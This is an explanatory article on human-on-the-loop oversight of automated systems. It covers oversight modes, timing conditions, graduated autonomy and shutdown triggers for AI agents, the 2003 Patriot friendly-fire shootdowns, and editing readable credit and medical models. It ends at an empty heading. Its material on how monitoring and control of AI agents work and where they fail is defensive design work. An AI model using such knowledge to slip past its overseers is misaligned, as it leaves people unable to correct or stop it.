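# Human-on-the-loop oversight: seeing what drives automated decisions and changing it afterwards

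## What human-on-the-loop oversight means

In human-on-the-loop oversight, an automated system decides and acts by default, while a person, called the supervisor, watches and can stop it, correct it or change how it decides. For example, a bank's fraud filter might block a suspicious card payment on its own, and an analyst could then release the payment or loosen the filter.

The term is usually used alongside two others. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, no decision takes effect until a person has contributed to it. In a human-out-of-the-loop arrangement, the system decides and nobody can intervene. Organisations often choose to keep a person on the loop because the system decides faster, or more often, than people could approve its decisions one by one. For the same reason, a supervisor may see only a small share of the decisions, or see them too late to prevent harm. Anyone who designs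 or judges such an arrangement therefore needs to know exactly what the supervisor can change, and when.

### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines "in the loop" and "on the loop" by a person's causal effect on a decision, because the positions these words describe tell a designer little. The definitions rely on the default path, which is the course a decision process takes when nobody outside it steps in. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the default path produces a decision anyway, but they could prevent, modify or override it, or change the process itself. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch that can redirect the process.

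A mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop, even if she clicks "approve" four hundred times a day without reading, because no decision goes out without her approval. A veto window is a fixed delay in which a person may block a decision that will otherwise take effect, so decisions still go out when that person is absent. A buyer could easily mistake one for the other, since both screens may show the same case details and the same button for rejecting. But when reviewers have too much work, a sign-off system builds up a backlog, while a veto system lets decisions take effect without anyone having looked at them.

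Most of the time, a supervisor on the loop does not intervene. According to Baum and Laux, this inaction makes no causal difference to the decision that went through, but it still has value if the supervisor was attentive and would have stopped a faulty one. They use the term "human oversight" only for a person who is systematically prepared for the task and able to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce risks substantially. The official with her four hundred approvals does not meet that standard, even though she is in the loop. A well-prepared supervisor on the loop may protect people better than she does, which matters for interpreting the legal duties of oversight.

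### Real-time, periodic and advance oversight

Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of on-the-loop oversight by when the supervisor acts. In real-time oversight (which they call "synchronous"), a person can intervene before a particular decision takes effect, however long the delay. Holding decisions overnight so that a reviewer can pull some out before morning therefore still counts as real-time oversight. In periodic ("asynchronous") oversight, a person reviews logs or audits each day or week and then corrects the system's later behaviour, for instance by adjusting its settings or having developers retrain it. With advance ("anticipatory") oversight, a person sets limits or permissions before the system operates and revises them based on what it then does.

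Every design choice limits what a system will do later, so a definition of advance oversight must distinguish it from design. Baum and Laux require that the limits apply to a system already in service and fit a specific deployment. Most importantly, someone must be able to revise the limits after seeing the results, because a limit that nobody can revise during the system's life is part of the design.

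Their main illustration is a self-driving car. The car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, so for lane changes the human is in the loop. It picks its own route around traffic, but the human can overrule the choice, so for routing the human is on the loop in real time. In an emergency the car brakes by itself, too fast for anyone to intervene. A person can still exercise advance oversight by adjusting the distance at which braking triggers, or the sensitivity of the trigger, before the car sets off, perhaps within limits set by law. Calling the whole car "on the loop" would therefore be wrong for lane changes and misleading for braking.

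The example also indicates which kinds of oversight remain possible when a system acts too fast for its supervisor. Real-time oversight, the only mode that can correct the case at hand, is lost first. Periodic and advance oversight remain because they act on the process and don't have to keep pace with single decisions. Baum and Laux suggest that advance oversight may stay workable for AI agents (systems that carry out chains of actions on their own) where speed, opacity and scale make the other modes unworkable. Their paper is conceptual, though, and leaves that idea to be developed in later work. Acting on the process also has an obvious drawback, since a badly set trigger distance affects every emergency stop until somebody notices.

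### Decision parameters and changes after the fact

The trigger distance is a decision parameter, which is a setting that helps determine what the system decides. Thresholds, weights, rules, costs, instructions and permissions are also decision parameters. Much of a supervisor's power comes from being able to see and change these parameters, often after a decision has gone wrong. "Changing it afterwards" can mean three very different things, as a refused loan shows.

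Suppose a lender's system refuses every applicant who scores below 620. On Monday it refuses a woman who scores 612. On Tuesday a loan officer opens her file, finds that her recent pay rise is missing, and grants the loan. This reversal, or override, changes only her decision and leaves the cutoff at 620, so the system still refuses a man who scores 612 on Wednesday.

The lender might lower the cut-off to 600 instead. The man who applies on Wednesday now gets his loan, and so does everyone after him who scores between 600 and 619. The woman from Monday gains nothing unless she applies again, because the lender has changed a parameter for later decisions without revising earlier ones.

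To help her and others like her, the lender would have to go back through the past year's refusals, find everyone who scored between 600 and 619, and decide their cases again. It can do this only if it kept the scores. Even then, some of those people will have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms or lost the house they wanted to buy.

A supplier who promises that staff can "correct the system afterwards" may mean that they can reverse a refusal, reopen a year of refusals, or set a new cut-off. Only the new cut-off matches one of Baum and Laux's modes, periodic oversight. Reversing or reopening refusals that have already reached applicants comes too late to count as real-time oversight, and it doesn't change later decisions. Baum and Laux leave after-the-fact auditing outside their scope, so a designer who uses their scheme has to provide for reversal and reopening separately.

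### Where the terms came from

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a ten-level scale of automation, from full human control to full computer control, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was a reply to the popular view that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but he said the original report was never meant to provide any.

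A version of the scale from 2000 puts the sign-off at level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and the veto window at level 6, where the human has a limited time to object before the computer acts. The move from level 5 to level 6 is just one more step towards automation on the scale, but Baum and Laux think it changes the person's causal role in kind. Engineers had already noticed how odd the supervisor's job was becoming. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of posts with very high responsibility and very little to do, in which the operator occasionally fine-tuned the system's parameters and stood by for failures.

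The loop vocabulary has an especially long history in the debate about weapons. The US Air Force had already written of people moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop" before Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* in 2012. *Losing Humanity* defined three categories. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, an on-the-loop weapon does so under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does so without any human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, also counted a weapon as effectively out of the loop if supervision was too limited to have any practical effect.

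The cases in that report show that in-the-loop and on-the-loop control can be hard to tell apart in practice, and that neither leaves much room for judgement when the operator has only a fraction of a second. The C-RAM is an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Human Rights Watch quotes the writer Peter Singer, who described its operator as having only a veto, half a second to use it, and little inclination to challenge the machine (a tendency known as automation bias). But a US Army publication stated that a human operator certifies the target, which would make the same gun an in-the-loop weapon. Israel's Iron Dome needs a human command to fire, according to the report, but the operator has to give it almost at once. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator who "monitored" the German Mantis system could override it. If the operator could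 not, and had no influence over its settings either, nobody was on the loop.

The Pentagon's directive on such weapons, by contrast, treats the on-the-loop type as a kind of autonomous weapon and calls it a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out in a review.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) for the European Commission, defines human-on-the-loop more broadly still, as the capability for people to intervene while the system is being designed and to monitor its operation. This definition does not mention an operator's power to override a single action, which is central to the weapons definition. The group defines human-in-the-loop as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, so a person who could step into each decision but need not do so is in the loop for the expert group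 and on the loop for Baum and Laux. Anyone who meets the phrase in a contract or policy should check which meaning the drafters intended.

### Who does the overseeing

One supervisor rarely holds all the powers described so far. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into at least three layers and illustrate them with a hospital where an AI tool examines head scans for bleeding. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in the report on one patient. In the systemic layer, someone checks across many cases whether the tool's accuracy drifts over time, and developers eventually retrain it. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual obligations, for instance by using patients' reports to demand that retraining. People in each layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and they pass problems they cannot fix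 to another layer.

Baum and Laux's modes classify oversight by when it happens, while these layers classify it mainly by who carries it out and with what authority. Both distinctions matter in practice, because a radiologist can't retrain the tool, and a developer who studies monthly error rates will be too late to help the current patient. Some faults, such as unfair treatment of different groups, show up only across many decisions, so Gaube and colleagues assign the fairness check to people who work with aggregate data over days or weeks. Such checks can continue even when there are too many cases to inspect individually. Adding overseers does not always improve oversight, however. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found two designated overseers and a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

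The layers also help when one person has conflicting roles. A radiologist who must approve every report is both part of the process and supposed to check it from outside. Baum and Laux warn that this weakens critical distance. When front-line work cannot be separated from checking, they recommend an independent overseer in a higher layer. Long exposure to a system can have a similar effect on someone who is purely on the loop. They contrast an operator who judges warehouse robots by an independent understanding of the warehouse with a clinician who has overseen an intensive-care warning system for so long that its predictions have shaped her own sense of which patients are in danger. She can override the system, but this long exposure may keep her from noticing its errors.

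### The charge of "humanwashing"

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather drop "loop" terms altogether. They argue in *Humanwashing* that companies and commentators use these terms to suggest safety without stating what any person does, much as "greenwashing" suggests environmental care. They mainly criticise "human in the loop", but they find "on the loop" no more informative.

Part of Wilson and colleagues' case is historical. The remotely controlled machines in Sheridan's work had a real loop, in which information travelled from the sensors to a controller and instructions travelled back to the actuators. An engineer could extend that loop to include a person. A system that decides on loans or benefits has no such return path, because its information comes from many places and the outcome does not routinely go back to them. Wilson and colleagues also distinguish a loop of control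 from a loop of information. Someone who asks a colleague to "keep me in the loop" wants news and does not normally expect to act on it. Confusing the two meanings can make a person who only receives reports sound like a person in charge.

Baum and Laux also dislike the metaphor, and their definition addresses this confusion. Under it, someone who receives reports but cannot change a decision or the process behind it is neither in the loop nor on it. The definition also specifies what happens if the person does nothing, which sales language tends to leave vague.

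The causal definition of on-the-loop oversight leaves much of the objection unanswered. Wilson and colleagues treat who acts by default as only one of many dimensions of how people and machines combine. They also ask what the person can see and whether intervening has any meaningful effect. A switch nobody has ever used satisfies the causal definition, and so does a half-second veto, provided that an operator could in principle use it in time. Baum and Laux accept this, so they add preparation and real capacity as separate conditions for oversight. Showing that a given supervisor meets those conditions takes evidence, which Wilson and colleagues propose to collect by observing people at work and surveying how often they override the system and how often they go along with it. An organisation that claims to keep people on the loop could start by checking its own logs for how many decisions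 the system made last month, how many of them a supervisor opened, and how many changed as a result.

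## Choosing which decisions may run without prior approval

An organisation that automates decisions has to choose which of them may take effect before anyone has approved them. One answer rarely suits a whole system, since the same car may ask before it changes lanes and brake in an emergency on its own. A designer can instead list the kinds of decision that the system makes and ask four questions about each kind:

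1. How soon does harm follow a wrong decision?
2. Can anyone reverse the decision, and would that undo the harm?
3. How many decisions of this kind does the system make?
4. How bad is the worst one?

How quickly a decision can cause harm determines which kinds of supervision are possible. The other answers help to decide which of these is worth the resources it requires.

As with the refused loans, a reversal may come too late to undo a decision's harm. When a system makes many decisions, staff cannot read them all, and rare errors happen more often. A system that sends three payments a second sends 259,200 a day, so an error that affects one payment in a million will occur about every four days.

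Severity should be judged by the worst case because an average hides it. Most payments are small, but a single large one could empty a company's account. The US military's safety standard already has a severity scale, which *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reproduces. A mishap counts as catastrophic if it causes death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. Reversible significant environmental damage falls one category lower. The standard combines severity with how often a mishap is likely to happen over the life of the equipment, so it also takes volume into account.

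Delay can also do harm, so a designer has to weigh that against the harm of a wrong decision. A fraud check that holds up a hospital's order for medicine may do more harm than the fraud it is meant to prevent.

### The timing condition

Real-time supervision is possible only if harm takes longer to arrive than the supervisor takes to respond:

time to harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the action to take effect

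Suppose a fault makes a payment system send three payments a second to the wrong accounts. The supervisor notices after 20 seconds. She spends 40 seconds working out what is wrong and 30 seconds deciding to stop the system. Pressing the button and halting the payments takes another 10 seconds. In those 100 seconds, the system sends 300 payments to the wrong accounts.

The bank could add a veto window for every payment. With a 60-second window, the first faulty payments would leave 40 seconds before the stop takes effect, and 120 would get through. With a 120-second window, none would get through, and the supervisor would have 20 seconds to spare.

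A veto window works only if a supervisor can freeze the whole queue with one action. If supervisors had to judge each payment separately, taking 70 seconds to understand it and decide, the bank would need 210 of them to keep up with three payments a second. The window therefore helps much more against a fault that visibly affects many payments than against a single wrong payment that looks like all the others.

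A designer should also test the condition with slow responses, such as when a supervisor is already dealing with another alarm, because if the average is 100 seconds, many responses take longer. The time it takes to notice a problem is often the hardest part to estimate. If the earliest sign of trouble is a customer's complaint the next morning, a two-minute delay doesn't help. The window also slows every correct payment. Few people would mind waiting two minutes for a refund, but a trading firm could hardly hold its orders that long, even though faulty orders can do enormous damage within an hour, as they did at Knight Capital in 2012.

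Hobbs and Li likewise match the human role to the time available. They consider approval more appropriate when long periods pass between decisions, as in planning a trajectory, and on-the-loop supervision appropriate when people may not decide fast enough and not every decision needs their approval. But a person who is too slow to approve a decision may also be too slow to veto it, because she has to understand the case either way. With on-the-loop supervision, decisions no longer wait for her approval, but she has no more time to understand them.

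### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot batteries

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. These cases are useful because investigators examined how much the Patriot crews could have done to prevent the shootdowns.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic moves the crew from in the loop to on the loop. Hawley is an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and led the Army's internal work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns, so his account is informed, though personal.

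The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when its descent matched the computer's profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the missile battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their radar display showed the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent the radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft and got no reply.

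Earlier choices had shaped what the crew saw in that minute. The classification criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the inquiry found that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for one of the identification signals that all coalition aircraft used. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

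The inquiry also concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault unknown to its crew, and that a reply from working equipment would have prevented the engagement. A separate US Central Command investigation found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

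The accounts differ on the crew's role. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, whereas Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Either way, the crew had time to press a button within a minute but little chance of discovering that the label was wrong. Requiring sign-off would have meant asking the same people to decide using the same symbol.

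After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. Hawley reports that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a target and found the F/A-18. Hawley doesn't say how long the crews had.

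Central Command confirmed that a battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Central Command also said in its summary that staff had violated procedures for obtaining launch status, if NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of a news story, quotes it correctly. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Both explanations may be partly right, but only Hawley's accounts for why an order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire.

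The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, there were potentially millions of occasions for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a failure that was very unlikely on any one occasion could be expected to kill someone. The Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

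Investigators and commanders responded by asking for more human control. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that an Army briefing recommended manual operation, and the Defense Science Board called for more operator oversight of major actions. The Air Force went further and required its own authorisation for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission to fire.

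Hawley's early studies found automatic mode unsuitable against conventional aircraft, which supports requiring approval to fire at them. But a rule that required approval for aircraft and let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles would have failed in both shootdowns, because the system had put its target in the wrong category. A bank that requires approval for transfers to new recipients has the same weakness if a fraudster can make a new recipient look like an old one.

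### Limits set in advance

The case for advance oversight is that it still works when harm arrives before anyone can respond, because the machine enforces the limits at its own speed. Baum and Laux also point out that people who set limits judge whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough, whereas live supervisors judge whether a decision was acceptable.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force installed on F-16 fighters from 2014, shows that automated decisions can work without prior approval. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and it acts only after a human pilot would have acted. Unnecessary interventions are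 therefore meant to be rare, and they usually take control from the pilot for only a moment.

The main objection is that nobody can list every failure beforehand. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. He writes that operators have to handle those situations, if they have the time and expertise. The people who chose Patriot's criteria had considered many missiles, but a descending Tornado jet with a broken transponder still met the criteria.

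Limits set in advance are much safer when they depend on something the system can measure directly. A computer can calculate whether an aircraft's path would hit the ground, but Patriot had to infer from incomplete evidence what an object was and whose side it was on, and a wrong inference could kill people.

The objection also applies less to limits on effects than to lists of causes. A bank might cap payments to first-time recipients at £50,000 an hour. This limits the hourly loss on those payments whether the cause is a software fault or a thief, and the bank doesn't need to foresee either. However, the cap lets through errors that stay below it, and it will sometimes block honest customers on a busy day. A cap doesn't help when a single decision is disastrous, such as firing a missile at a friendly aircraft.

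So the argument from speed shows that we shouldn't rely on live supervision, but it doesn't show that limits are enough. Somebody still has to look for unforeseen failures, which can be found only in tests or after the event. Revising the limits is also risky. Commanders added the standby rule as a limit after the Tornado was lost. Eleven days after that loss, with the rule in place and the system in automatic mode, a precaution triggered a launch. Anyone who changes one limit should test it together with the settings that stay the same.

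### Graduated autonomy

The answers to the four questions can change as an organisation learns how a system behaves. Under graduated autonomy, people approve most actions at first and relax that requirement as the system's measured performance allows. In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a safety research agenda, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers of AI agents take this approach instead of fixing the level of autonomy once.

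Some decisions should require prior human approval however good the system's record is. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to require it for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and anything beyond boundaries the user has set (cited in Bengio et al.). OpenAI applied similar rules to Operator, its web-browsing agent. Users had to confirm actions with real-world consequences and actively watch the agent on sensitive sites such as email, and the agent declined some high-risk operations.

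A good record cannot settle whether the most serious decisions may run without prior approval, because ruling out rare errors takes too many checks. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 300 checks without an error, a bank can therefore be fairly confident only that its error rate is below 1 per cent. At three payments a second, that would still allow up to 2,592 wrong payments a day. To show that there is fewer than one error in 100,000 decisions, reviewers would need about 300,000 clean checks. A clean record can therefore justify relaxing approval for small refunds long before it provides any evidence about a disaster that happens once in a million cases.

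The record also has to measure the agent's own performance. If staff correct the agent's proposals before they take effect, the final decisions will look better than the agent's own work. If staff approve proposals without reading them (approval fatigue), the agent will appear to need no corrections. Reviewers should therefore independently judge a random sample of the agent's original proposals.

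Bengio and colleagues say much less about when to take autonomy away again. Their guidance on stopping agents comes closest: organisations should set thresholds for intervening, in proportion to how serious an anomaly is, with responses that range from slowing an agent down to shutting it off. A designer can derive more specific triggers from what a performance record covers, which is one version of a system doing one kind of work under certain conditions. Approval should return when:

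- the supplier changes the model, its instructions or the tools it can use;
- the cases differ from those that reviewers checked, for example because the bank has entered a new market;
- errors in the random sample exceed a rate agreed beforehand;
- a single error is grave enough to cast doubt on the whole record;
- reviewers stop checking samples, so that nobody knows the current error rate.

Restoring the approval requirement should take less evidence than relaxing it did. An unnecessary week of approvals wastes staff time, but waiting for statistical certainty about a fault lets it harm more people.

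The Army's experience with Patriot shows what can happen without such triggers. According to Hawley, apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 led the Army to trust automatic mode, even as the Army reduced its crews' training and experience. That record came from a different war, and there had been anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Exercises before 2003 had also shown that the identification equipment performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board was somewhat puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Under a rule agreed in advance, those exercises would have been a reason to restrict automatic fire.

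### What human review costs

Approval takes up the time of people who are often expensive. *Where AI agents pay off* (McKinsey, 2026) puts human oversight at 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of an AI agent doing a customer-service task in banking. Tokens, the units of text that AI suppliers charge for, account for another 20 to 25 per cent. On these figures, halving the cost of human oversight would cut variable costs by 35 to 38 per cent, compared with 10 to 13 per cent for halving the price of tokens.

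The figure leaves out fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, and McKinsey does not explain how it arrived at the number. For a different task, opening accounts for new bank customers, McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of the agent's runs. It also notes that tokens cost far more in work such as writing code, so oversight would make up a smaller share of the cost there.

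A high share does not show that a bank reviews too much, either, since the share also rises when tokens become cheaper. Whether a review is worth paying for depends on what it prevents:

cost of a review < chance of an error × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss avoided

Suppose a review costs £5, one decision in 100 is wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors. The review pays for itself only if catching an error saves more than £1,000 on average. A bank could justify it for large transfers but not for £20 refunds. If tired reviewers catch only one error in ten, the threshold rises to £5,000. Adding cases to their queue can therefore make every review less valuable by tiring them further.

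In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, similarly proposes setting the level of oversight by customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. Uncertainty is a useful addition to the four questions because it lets a bank send a person only the doubtful cases within one type of decision. Pan's company sells to firms that build such systems, but he accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. McKinsey advises redesigning the work so that fewer exceptions arise, which saves review time without removing the reviewer.

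### Matching decisions to supervision

The table combines the four questions. If a decision fits more than one row, it is safer to start with the stricter arrangement, and a good record may later justify relaxing it.

| Kind of decision | Example | Supervision | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few, grave and hard to reverse, but able to wait | A large transfer to a new recipient | Approval | Reviewers have time to examine each case |
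| Hard to reverse, too many to approve, able to wait for minutes | Ordinary outgoing payments | Veto window | The window is longer than a slow response, and one action stops the whole queue |
| Harm builds up slowly enough for someone to interrupt it | Warehouse robots choosing their routes | Live monitoring | The timing condition holds without any added delay |
| Many, minor and easy to reverse | Sorting documents or updating an internal workflow | Periodic review | Reviewers check random samples and can reopen earlier decisions |
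| Harm comes too fast for anyone to respond, but the system can measure the danger directly | Preventing an aircraft from hitting the ground | Periodic review of limits set in advance | Someone can revise the limits and test them with the other settings |
| Harm comes fast, the worst error is grave, and the evidence is ambiguous | Firing at an unidentified aircraft | Approval, even if some shots then come too late | The approver has information that the system lacks |

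## Showing and changing thresholds, rules and readable models

A supervisor who has no time to read every loan application can still change how a system treats all of them, because the system applies the same decision parameters to each one. To do this well, she has to see what a parameter does and predict what changing it will do. This is easiest with thresholds, rules and readable models, meaning models whose actual decision rule a person can inspect.

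### Cut-offs and the costs behind them

Suppose a lender's model estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting, and the system refuses anyone above 20 per cent. A loan that the borrower repays earns the lender £300, and a default costs it £2,000. If the chance of default is p, the expected profit on a loan is:

300 × (1 − p) − 2,000 × p

This is zero when p is 300/2,300, or about 13 per cent. Above that point the lender loses money on the average loan, so a cut-off of 20 per cent is too generous. The lender therefore works out what a cut-off of 15 per cent would have done to last year's loans:

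| Cut-off | Loans approved | Defaults | Earned on repaid loans | Lost on defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 7,000 | 540 | £1,938,000 | £1,080,000 | £858,000 |
| 15 per cent | 6,000 | 360 | £1,692,000 | £720,000 | £972,000 |

The tighter cut-off would have turned away 1,000 borrowers, 180 of whom defaulted. The lender would have avoided £360,000 in losses and given up £246,000 in earnings from the other 820, for a net gain of £114,000. Tightening further to 13 per cent would add a little to that gain, since a loan with a 14 per cent chance of default loses £22 on average. A cut-off of 10 per cent would turn away profitable customers.

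If the supervisor's screen has only a slider for the cut-off, she has to guess where to put it. It is more useful to show her the two amounts and let the software calculate the cut-off:

cut-off = earnings on a good loan ÷ (earnings on a good loan + cost of a default)

Only the ratio between the two amounts matters, so a lender that earns £600 and loses £4,000 should use the same cut-off. The supervisor can check both amounts against the accounts. If the original lender starts recovering less from defaulters, so that a default costs it £2,700, its cut-off falls to 10 per cent without debate.

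The cost ratio also makes value judgements visible. The £300 leaves out what a refusal costs an applicant who would have repaid. If the lender decides to count that as another £100, the cut-off rises to 400/2,400, or about 17 per cent. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes how physicians preferred false alarms to missed cases when they adjusted a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For prostate cancer screening, where false alarms are much riskier, the team would lean towards accepting more missed cases to avoid them.

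The formula works only if the model's probabilities are right. If the model estimates a 13 per cent risk of default for a group of applicants and 18 per cent of them default, the lender loses money on them. The supervisor therefore needs to see, alongside the costs, how many borrowers in each band of estimated risk defaulted.

### Models made of curves

Moving the cut-off doesn't help much if the model scores one group of people wrongly. To correct that, a supervisor has to change the model itself, which is relatively easy with a generalized additive model. Such a model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

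score = constant + f₁(debt) + f₂(income) + f₃(years in job) + …

For yes-or-no outcomes, the score is usually the logarithm of the odds, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Say the constant is −2.0, an applicant's debt adds 0.5, her income subtracts 0.3, and everything else adds nothing. Her score is −1.8, a predicted 14 per cent chance of default, so a lender with a 13 per cent cut-off refuses her. If an expert lowers the debt curve by 0.2 at that level of debt, her predicted chance of default falls to 12 per cent and she gets the loan. Everyone else with the same debt gets a score 0.2 lower too, and the other curves don't change.

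*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example of why this matters. In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that said asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that treatment, they would have been at much higher risk, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent them home.

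The project's neural networks were the most accurate models, and they had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to correct it, but they decided against using the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. A network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, for instance, if pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, a simpler additive model with a single weight for most inputs. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find the weight and change it.

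Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the records of 14,199 of these patients, with 46 inputs for each. They trained an additive model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The additive model reached 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. So a readable model need not be less accurate, although the differences were small. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early treatment explained those two patterns as well.

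A model of this kind can still grow too large to take in. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, including ten that combined two inputs. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out what supposedly readable models would predict, and how the prediction would change if an input changed. People gave fewer correct answers as the number of arithmetic steps grew. A designer who promises a readable model should therefore check that the people who will supervise it can read it.

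### Editing a curve

Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a program that lets experts edit the curves of an additive model. The user picks an input, selects a stretch of its curve and chooses a tool. One tool draws a straight line between the stretch's two ends, and another flattens the stretch to the level of a neighbouring point. A third makes the curve rise (or fall) throughout, changing it as little as possible. The user can also delete the effect.

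The choice of tool can matter as much as the decision to edit. A physician on the team wanted the predicted risk of sepsis in children never to fall as their breathing rate rose further above normal. A straight line would have achieved this but also erased a plateau in the curve. Many children on that plateau have mild or moderate asthma or bronchiolitis and probably don't need treatment for sepsis. The team instead used the tool that changes the curve least, which kept the plateau.

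The team also edited the pneumonia model. They deleted the effect of asthma, so that the model gives patients with asthma an average risk. Wang and colleagues call this conservative because the risk arguably should be above average. They also found that the predicted risk dropped sharply for patients over 100, to about the level of people 30 years younger. The data included few patients that old, so the drop might have come from a few unusual cases. The physicians didn't want to deny care to very old people on such weak evidence, so the team raised the risk to that of slightly younger patients.

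After this edit, accuracy across the 5,000 patients loaded into the program fell by 0.0004, or two patients. Both errors were false alarms among the only 28 people the edit affected. The program also showed that women were overrepresented in this group, because women live longer on average. A supervisor who saw only the overall accuracy would have seen a negligible drop and missed both facts. These 5,000 patients came from the data used to train the model, so the figures don't measure how the edited model would perform on new patients.

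People who can all read a curve may still disagree about whether to change it. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The model rated people with almost no debt as slightly less likely to repay than people with a little debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because someone with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the score for people with no debt anyway. One didn't want to punish people for having no debt, and the other wanted a curve that never rose with debt and thought other inputs already covered experience. A third participant wouldn't change the curve without asking a finance expert, and a fourth kept the pattern but smoothed out small bumps.

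One participant worried that anyone with access to the tool could add any relationship they liked. An organisation should therefore decide who may edit a curve and who must approve the edit. The study is also better evidence about the tool's convenience than about its effect on decisions. The participants, volunteers who already worked with additive models, rated the tool highly, but nobody tested their edits on later loans. Wang and colleagues planned to monitor an edited sepsis model in a large hospital, which would be much stronger evidence.

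### Laying a rule over an existing model

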